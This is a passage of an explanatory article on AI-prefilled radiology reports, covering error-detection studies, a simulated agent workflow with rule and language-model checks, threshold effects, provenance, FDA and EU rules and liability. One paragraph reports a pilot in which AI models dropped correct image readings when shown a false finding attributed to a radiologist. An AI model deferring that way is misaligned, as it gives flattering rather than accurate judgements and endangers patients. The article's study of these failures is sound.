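| GPT-4 | 200 reports, some with planted errors | 82.7% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1, with examples | 100 reports with 64 planted errors | 84.4% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with examples | 800 real reports | Unknown | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1, without examples | 1,024 reports, each with a planted error | 66.5% | Not tested |
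| RadCLARE, trained for the task | 1,000 reports with 506 errors | 86.4% | 11.7% |

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises the study by Gertz and colleagues that produced the GPT-4 result. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the same errors, but the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds per report, compared with 3.5 seconds for GPT-4. *RadCLARE* describes a smaller model trained on 1.4 million Chinese reports.

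The two DeepSeek-R1 rows, both from Shen and colleagues, show why tests with planted errors make the software look more accurate than it is in practice. When half of the reports contained errors, few alerts were false. On real emergency reports, the same method flagged 207 of 800, and 90 of those alerts were false, although 17 of the 90 suggested useful improvements. Radiologists would have had to recheck about a quarter of all reports.

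*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) attributes many false alarms to overly literal comparison. The model flagged differences between the report's header and its text, or between sentences that were worded differently but medically compatible. The researchers removed the header and added a second pass, in which the model rechecked each suspected contradiction against the whole report and withdrew those that were acceptable in routine radiology.

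General-purpose models can also miss mistakes that any radiologist would notice. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted physically impossible statements in reports, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 found only 34% to 48% of them, depending on the type of scan. The models were older and were given no examples or special instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current system could do at its best. All of the test reports contained errors, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

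Negation errors are especially important because one missing "no" reverses the meaning of a sentence. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed a trained model's results, 50 for each type of error. Both agreed with the model on 84% of the transcription errors but only 24% of the negation errors. At least one agreed on 62% of the negation errors, so the radiologists disagreed with each other on 38%.

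### Fixed rules and language models compared

A check can follow fixed rules or use a language model's judgement. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulation run in October 2026. Six AI agents (language models that look up documents and make entries on their own) worked through invented cases, recording who had been told about a finding, preparing notes for cancer meetings and updating follow-up recommendations. In some cases, one document contained a misleading statement; for example, a transfer letter put a pneumothorax on the wrong side.

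Eleven rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The language model then checked for unsupported certainty, wrong negations, contradictions and omissions. Either check could block an entry and send it back for revision.

| Checks | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| None beyond standard system checks | 19.4% |
| Rules | 16.7% |
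| Rules and a language model | 13.2% |

The fall from 19.4% to 16.7% could be due to chance, but the overall fall to 13.2% is unlikely to be. The two layers together prevented about a third of the serious errors. They worked less well against misleading documents, where 17.4% of attempts still ended in a serious error. A rule can confirm that a letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not that the letter names the correct side. Using a larger language model as the checker did not reduce errors further in the two agents the researchers tried it with.

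About two-thirds of the blocked entries were correct. This was a minor problem for the agents because they could revise and resubmit, but a radiologist would have to read each alert and decide whether to ignore it. The study also involved no images and no radiologists editing reports, so its error rates don't apply to pre-filled templates.

### Checks that could find an omission

None of these text checks can detect the invented patient's pneumothorax if the report never mentions it. The software needs another source of information, usually the image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a checker for left–right errors that was 97.4% accurate using the text and 98.3% accurate when it could also use the image. The gain was small because text alone can reveal many left–right errors. The image could help much more with omissions, but the test didn't cover them.

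Fox and colleagues detected omissions better when they had a model list the facts in a transcript and check the note for each one than when they asked it whether anything was missing. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. This detection rate is still low, but the general question had produced no usable detection. In radiology, a second AI could list the abnormalities in the image and check the report for each one. A structured template with a field for pneumothorax gives the radiologist a similar list of specific questions.

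The second AI should probably commit to its own reading of the image before it sees the report. In a small pilot by Roy and colleagues, AI models answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. The most advanced model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was presented as a radiologist's statement, but in only one when it came from a software tool. The format of the finding also differed, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the radiologist's name. Still, a second AI that reads "No pneumothorax" in a signed report before it examines the image could repeat the radiologist's mistake.

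## Who decides what is recorded and who answers for it

A radiologist who signs a pre-filled report has formal authority over all of it. They can delete any entry, add any finding, or discard the draft and dictate their own. But other people have already influenced the report before the radiologist opens it. The department has written the template, a company has chosen which abnormalities its AI can report, and someone has set the confidence threshold for entering one.

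### Choices that come before the signature

Whoever designs the template decides which findings get a field. The template tested in Aachen had no field for pneumothorax. When left empty, it also led novices working without AI to report more false findings than they did in free text.

The AI's developer decides which findings the software can identify. a2z Radiology AI, an American company, says that its product a2z-Drafter detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Any other finding gets into the report only if the radiologist notices it.

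A model that writes free text is harder to test because it has no fixed list of findings. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, explains that drafts can contain thousands of different findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last image. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told her that testing every finding would be infeasible. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-founder of a2z, says that each of his product's 182 findings passed a separate evaluation. A fixed list restricts what the AI can contribute, but it lets a hospital ask how well the AI detects each finding.

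Thresholds are a third influence. Detection software usually calculates a score and reports a finding only if the score is high enough. Measurement software can also use thresholds. For example, CoLumbo, which measures the lower spine on MRI scans, labels measurements that fall outside set limits, according to its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record. In a fuller version of the record republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the user is responsible for confirming or modifying the settings. If those settings include the limits, two hospitals could use the same software on the same spine and get different labels.

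Defaults matter because they can enter a report without the radiologist making a decision. If a required field starts blank, the radiologist has to fill it in, which adds a click for every normal image.

The last influence is the effort a change takes. In a form like the one in Mainz, rejecting the false opacity takes one click, but adding the missed pneumothorax means finding the right field and entering the side and position. When removing an entry is easier than adding one, a tired radiologist will probably correct more of the AI's false findings than its omissions.

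### One threshold, two records

Suppose a hospital's AI gives every bedside chest radiograph a pneumothorax score from 0 to 100 and enters "pneumothorax" in the form if the score reaches 30. Staff complain about false alarms, so the hospital raises the threshold to 60. The hospital reports 1,000 radiographs before the change and 1,000 similar ones after it, with 50 real pneumothoraces in each set.

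The radiologists work the same way throughout. They keep 90% of the AI's correct entries and 20% of its false ones. When the AI leaves out a real pneumothorax, they find and add it 60% of the time. For simplicity, we assume they never add a false one.

| | Threshold 30 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Real pneumothoraces the AI enters | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| False pneumothoraces the AI enters | 100 | 20 |
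| Real ones in the signed reports | 36 + 6 = 42 | 18 + 18 = 36 |
| Omission errors | 8 | 14 |
| Commission errors | 20 | 4 |
| Signed reports that state a pneumothorax | 62 | 40 |

The number of reports with a pneumothorax falls by about a third, although the patients are no healthier and no radiologist has changed their habits. Someone studying the hospital's records might conclude that its doctors had become better at inserting lines into the large veins of the chest, a procedure that can puncture the lung.

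The higher threshold removes 16 false findings but causes six more missed ones. Deciding which matters more is a medical judgement, yet an IT department or a supplier could change the threshold without any radiologist knowing.

The number of real pneumothoraces in the signed reports is

$$R = P\,[\,sk + (1-s)\,a\,]$$

Here $P$ is the number of real pneumothoraces and $s$ is the share that the AI enters. Radiologists keep a share $k$ of those entries, and they find and add a share $a$ of the ones the AI leaves out. When the threshold changes $s$ by $\Delta s$, the record changes by

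$$\Delta R = P\,\Delta s\,(k-a) = 50 \times (-0.4) \times (0.9-0.6) = -6$$

If $k$ and $a$ were equal, the threshold would not affect how many real pneumothoraces reached the record, because radiologists would report just as many without the AI's entry. The larger the gap between them, the more the AI influences the record. In practice the two rates would not stay fixed. The pneumothoraces that the AI stops entering at the higher threshold may be fainter than the rest, and radiologists who see fewer false alarms may start to trust the AI more.

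### The case for filling in as much as possible

People forget to mention things, and they omit less when the form already contains the AI's findings. In Aachen, readers missed fewer real findings with the pre-filled template than with free text. Blankemeier claims that AI draft reports have another advantage, which is that a broad model may detect rare conditions that nobody has built a separate tool for.

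Consistent wording makes it easier to follow a patient over time. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* gives the example of a 7 mm lung nodule that several reports describe in slightly different words. Another radiologist will recognize it as the same nodule, but software that tracks follow-up scans may not. If every report records the size, position and comparison date the same way, the software can alert someone when a patient misses a scan.

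The wait for a report on outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to research cited by Aidoc (2026), a radiology AI company. In a press release from DeepHealth (2026), Jason Sinner, a radiologist at the imaging chain RadNet, describes opening a case with the findings, measurements and a preliminary report already in place. RadNet owns DeepHealth, so he is not a neutral source, but a radiologist with a long queue would understandably want this.

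Companies report large time savings from drafts. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes a pilot reader study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 18% for Cognita's chest radiograph model. The saving in live care at Northwestern was 15.5%, and one radiologist accounted for most of the hours saved.

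Harrison.ai reports that, on average across 14 types of urgent or important finding, its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed. For a patient with one of those abnormalities, a draft that includes it could matter much more than saving a few seconds.

### The case for the clinician going first

A second reading is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20 of 100 abnormalities, and their misses are unrelated. The radiologist would catch 16 of the AI's 20 misses, leaving four unrecorded. If the AI goes first and the radiologist overlooks half of those 16 because the AI hasn't flagged them, 12 go unrecorded. Real misses overlap more than this because faint abnormalities are hard for both to detect, but a radiologist who reads first still forms a judgment without the AI's influence.

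Harrison.ai's 63% figure supports using AI as a second reader at least as much as letting it write first. The company measured how many of an unaided radiologist's misses were in its drafts. A radiologist who reported first and then opened the draft could recover the same misses, without having seen the AI's mistakes beforehand. The figure doesn't measure how many false findings the drafts contained or whether radiologists would accept the true ones.

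Clinician-first reporting also lets radiologists choose wording that fits the patient and their own level of certainty, such as "possible small pneumothorax, suggest repeat film." If they edit a draft instead, they start from the AI's level of certainty and have to notice when it is wrong. Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the reader study of AIRead and has since evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. She also worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

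Responsibility is also clearer when radiologists dictate findings themselves. If a lawyer or colleague asks why the report mentions an opacity, a radiologist who dictated it can explain what they saw, but one who left the AI's sentence in place may only be able to say that it seemed reasonable.

This takes more time, so patients may wait longer. The delay is hard to justify for a bone-density score, which is quick to check, but easier to justify for a small pneumothorax on a bedside radiograph, where the AI is unreliable and a miss can be dangerous.

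### Designs in between

One compromise is to make the draft optional, as Northwestern did. Radiologists can then look at the image before deciding whether to open the draft, but nothing stops them from opening it first. Asking for the draft could also become a habit.

Another option is to put the AI's findings in each radiologist's own template. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product that does this in two versions of the dictation program PowerScribe. The practice chooses the AI model, which may be commercial, open-source or its own. The radiologist keeps a familiar layout and avoids rewriting text in a colleague's style, which radiologists at Northwestern had to do. The AI is still the first to judge which findings are present. A familiar template could also make the AI's statements harder to tell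 apart from the radiologist's own, unless the software marks them.

A more cautious design limits the AI to measurements. Remedy Logic's software for lumbar spine MRI, for example, outlines structures and measures them. According to Innolitics, the user checks or corrects the measurements, then writes their own report, which can include some or all of them. The radiologist keeps control of the wording, the diagnosis and any recommendation, but saves little time on the rest of the report.

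*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, a May 2026 paper by two people at the Dubai company Xylemed, goes furthest in trying to combine drafting by software with clinician control. It proposes that software draft the Impression from "confirmed or evidence-linked" findings.

The paper's wording requires only an evidence link or confirmation, which weakens the rule. An evidence link can be an outline that an AI drew on the image, so a finding might qualify because the AI marked it, even if nobody has confirmed it. A hospital that wants the stricter rule would have to require confirmation for every finding in the Impression.

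The paper also notes that normal statements often have no specific evidence to link to. Software can link "7 mm nodule" to a measurement, but "no pneumothorax" refers to the whole lung. The proposed support for such statements includes template defaults, a completed workflow and the radiologist's review, which are the same things that let a missed pneumothorax through in an ordinary template. The proposed architecture has not been tested in a trial, so nobody knows yet how much time it would save or how many errors it would prevent.

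### Keeping track of who wrote what

Provenance is a record of whether each statement came from the AI, a template default or the clinician. Suppose the invented patient's lung collapses further overnight and the hospital wants to know what went wrong. The signed report has three statements, which look alike. A provenance record could show this:

| Statement | Where it came from | What the radiologist did | In the signed report? |
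|---|---|---|---|
| Mild left pleural effusion | AI | Left it unchanged | Yes |
| Opacity in the right lung | AI | Rejected it | No |
| No pneumothorax | Default text | Left it unchanged | Yes |
| Heart size normal | Radiologist | Dictated it | Yes |

With this record, the hospital can see that the false "No pneumothorax" came from the template, and might change the default. If it had come from the AI, the hospital would need to check the AI instead. If the radiologist had dictated it, changing the software would not help.

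Hospitals differ in how much of this they could reconstruct. The University of Pennsylvania keeps every AI value, while the Mainz platform deletes the AI's file. Even a complete record of the AI's output doesn't show what the radiologist saw on the screen or did with it.

*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* proposes storing a source, review status and time for each item, along with the software version where relevant. The system would also keep the AI's suggestions, the user's edits, changes to fields, the template version and the final approval. The hospital in the threshold example should also record the threshold, because otherwise nobody could explain why the number of pneumothoraces had fallen.

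Such labels don't show how carefully a radiologist reviewed the AI's work. The paper's sample record marks an AI outline as "ai_generated_reviewed", which would be true whether the radiologist studied the outline for a minute or clicked past it in a second. Recorded times and edits give some idea of how careful a review was, but a radiologist can check a correct entry thoroughly without leaving any evidence of the check.

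The AI findings that radiologists reject are the most sensitive part of the record. They can be evidence that the AI found something the radiologist left out, which a patient's lawyer would want to see. Some departments may be tempted to delete them for this reason, but they would then lose the best way to learn which AI suggestions their radiologists wrongly dismiss.

### When signed reports become training data

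Companies and hospitals train AI on signed reports, as Northwestern and Aachen did. Once AI has pre-filled such reports, the next model is trained partly on the previous model's output.

Comparing the AI with signed reports can make it seem better than it is. In the threshold example, the AI detects 20 of 50 real pneumothoraces at the higher threshold, a sensitivity of 40%. If the hospital doesn't know which 50 are real, it might use the signed reports as the reference instead. These contain 40 pneumothoraces, of which the AI had entered 22 (18 real and four false), so its sensitivity appears to be 55%. This figure is too high because radiologists accepted some of the AI's mistakes and missed some of the same pneumothoraces as the AI.

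A new model trained on these reports would learn that the 14 missed pneumothoraces were normal and that four normal images showed a pneumothorax. The effects of the old threshold would carry over into the new model even after the hospital had changed the setting. If radiologists catch more with AI than without it, AI-assisted reports may still be more accurate overall. But the remaining errors will tend to be the ones the AI already makes, and more data of the same kind won't correct them.

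A provenance record offers some protection because developers could use it to give less weight to AI statements that nobody edited, or leave them out. But if they used only edited drafts, they would train mostly on cases the AI got wrong. A safer test set would be a sample of images that radiologists report without seeing the AI's output.

*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* recommends that hospitals specify whether a supplier may use their data to improve its models, under what consent or contract, and how to keep those data apart from routine care. Suppliers have an interest in these terms. DeepHealth, for example, advertises that its Reporting Pro software adapts to doctors' feedback when summarising and structuring findings. A hospital that buys such a product should ask which doctors' feedback the software uses and which doctors' reports change as a result.

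### What the FDA has cleared

In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software that interprets medical images. The most common route is clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.

The FDA has cleared software that produces part of a report from images. CoLumbo exports its spine measurements to a written report, described as "draft report content", for the user to revise and approve. Innolitics' *ScanDiags Ortho L-Spine MR-Q* uses almost the same words for another spine product. Both texts say that the software does not produce or recommend a diagnosis. AccessGUDID's *Us2.v1*, an entry in the US government's device database, describes heart ultrasound software "automatically producing a full report with measurements", though it says that the software has not been validated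 for valve disease, tumours or clots in the heart.

These products fill a report with numbers. Other tools use generative AI to write the findings from an image. The FDA had not authorised any of these tools by June 2026, according to Palmer. Companies can't sell them in the United States until the FDA does. Some radiology practices already use them in research studies approved by an ethics board, and Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try Aidoc's First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

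| Product | What it drafts | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CoLumbo | Spine measurements | Cleared |
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Chest radiograph report | Breakthrough designation, March 2026; not cleared |
| Aidoc First Read | Chest radiograph report | Breakthrough designation, June 2026, for four findings; not cleared |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Radiology report | Breakthrough designation, November 2026; not cleared |
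| a2z-Drafter | Findings for a CT report | Not cleared; certified in the EU |

An FDA breakthrough designation gives a company more frequent contact with the agency, more flexibility in designing trials and priority review. It is not approval, and the company still has to show that the product works. According to Harrison.ai's press release, only 16% of breakthrough devices have received permission to go on sale. The designation can also be narrower than the product. First Read analyses chest radiographs broadly, but its designation covers only four life-threatening findings.

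In January 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had cleared software that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 urgent conditions and moves affected patients up the queue. Report drafting, which uses the same underlying model, was still in development. Clearance covers a particular use, so a hospital can't assume that a cleared model is also cleared to write reports.

Natoe AI (2026), a Florida company that reports scans remotely, advertises "FDA-cleared AI-generated structured pre-read drafts" in a press release, without naming a device or giving a clearance number. In a directory listing, it describes its product as FDA-approved models that analyse the images, combined with language models that write the preliminary report. The clearance may therefore cover only the image analysis. The listing is a weak source, and the company could have a clearance it didn't mention. A hospital should ask for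 the number and read what the FDA cleared the software to do.

Regulatory status also matters when a product combines AI tools. DeepHealth's Reporting Pro brings findings from FDA-cleared detection tools into a report, then uses generative AI to organise them and draft an Impression. Presto can take findings from any vision-language model, so a practice needs to check the regulatory status of both Presto and the model it connects.

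Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model. The disagreement may be about definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as conversation wrapped around a fixed medical protocol. The product follows up with patients between visits and does not draft radiology reports.

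### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, so companies have no new requirements to meet.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. A draft report would probably score low for independence, since a radiologist has to sign it, and high for harm if it could hide a pneumothorax. But the FDA would look at what a function does in practice. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive. By the same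 logic, adding "the radiologist must review" may not make a draft low-risk if radiologists sign most drafts unchanged.

The paper proposes testing these products in a way modeled on how doctors qualify. A model would first take standard tests of knowledge, safety and reliability, including whether it expresses false confidence. The company would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, starting with old patient data and progressing to prospective studies. One option is shadow deployment, in which the AI runs on real patients' data but doctors don't see its output. Northwestern tested its pneumothorax alerts this way.

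In a shadow deployment, no radiologist sees the AI's drafts, so a hospital can measure how many errors the drafts contain but not how many of them radiologists would correct. It needs both numbers for pre-filled reports, so at least some testing has to involve radiologists editing drafts with the images in front of them.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because monitoring catches failures no early study could predict. Innolitics advises companies that would benefit from cheaper approval, but its argument is partly convincing for radiology drafts, since serious errors can be too rare to appear in a study of a few hundred reports. Monitoring would work only if someone compared the drafts with independent readings. Using signed reports as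 the standard would repeat the 55% mistake in the pneumothorax example.

In the paper, the FDA also asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates to models they get from other companies, and it suggests contracts and technical controls. Such an update could shift the AI's scores and change the record, as happened when the hospital raised its threshold, but nobody at the hospital would have made the decision.

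Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two scales relate to the agency's three existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years.

### Human oversight in Europe

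The European Union has moved faster on at least one product. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that a2z-Drafter had been certified under the EU's medical device rules as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. The software can support triage, detection and report drafting. It supplies a list of findings with their details, which the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text.

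Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse what it produces. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, as is the case for Class IIb devices. These duties were due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

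Almost any reporting product can meet Article 14's literal requirement that a person be able to override it, since a radiologist can always edit the text. How effective the oversight is depends on details the article doesn't specify, such as whether the radiologist sees the image before the AI's text and how many clicks a correction takes. Article 14 does mention automation bias, which at least gives regulators a reason to ask about these details.

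### Who answers for a mistake

Companies and professional bodies both place final responsibility on the radiologist who signs the report. The proofreading that the American College of Radiology asks for can catch a contradiction or a wrong word, but not that the hypothetical patient's pneumothorax was left out, because the text still makes sense without it.

According to a2z, the doctor independently reviews the complete study, and Northwestern's radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. Blankemeier instead describes radiologists moving from dictating reports to checking quality, editing and reviewing statements. If a radiologist still reads the whole image independently, a draft can save only writing time. If the savings come from reading less, the radiologist has signed an attestation to work they did not fully do.

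Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling an AI that was right. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) gave American adults hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained no clear protection. Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The experiment measured opinions about short written cases, so it can't predict what a real jury would decide after hearing expert witnesses.

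Even so, a radiologist who expected to be judged this way would have a reason to leave doubtful AI findings in the report. In the threshold example, suppose radiologists at the lower threshold kept 40% of the AI's false pneumothoraces instead of 20%, just to be safe. The signed reports would contain 40 commission errors instead of 20, and more patients would get unnecessary repeat scans or chest drains.

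A radiologist reporting one patient at a time also can't see that a threshold has moved or that a supplier's update has made the AI worse at detecting small pneumothoraces. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that it is still unclear who is responsible for making sure AI systems don't get worse over time. She thinks suppliers should ensure that their products keep working, which in her experience they don't always do, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.
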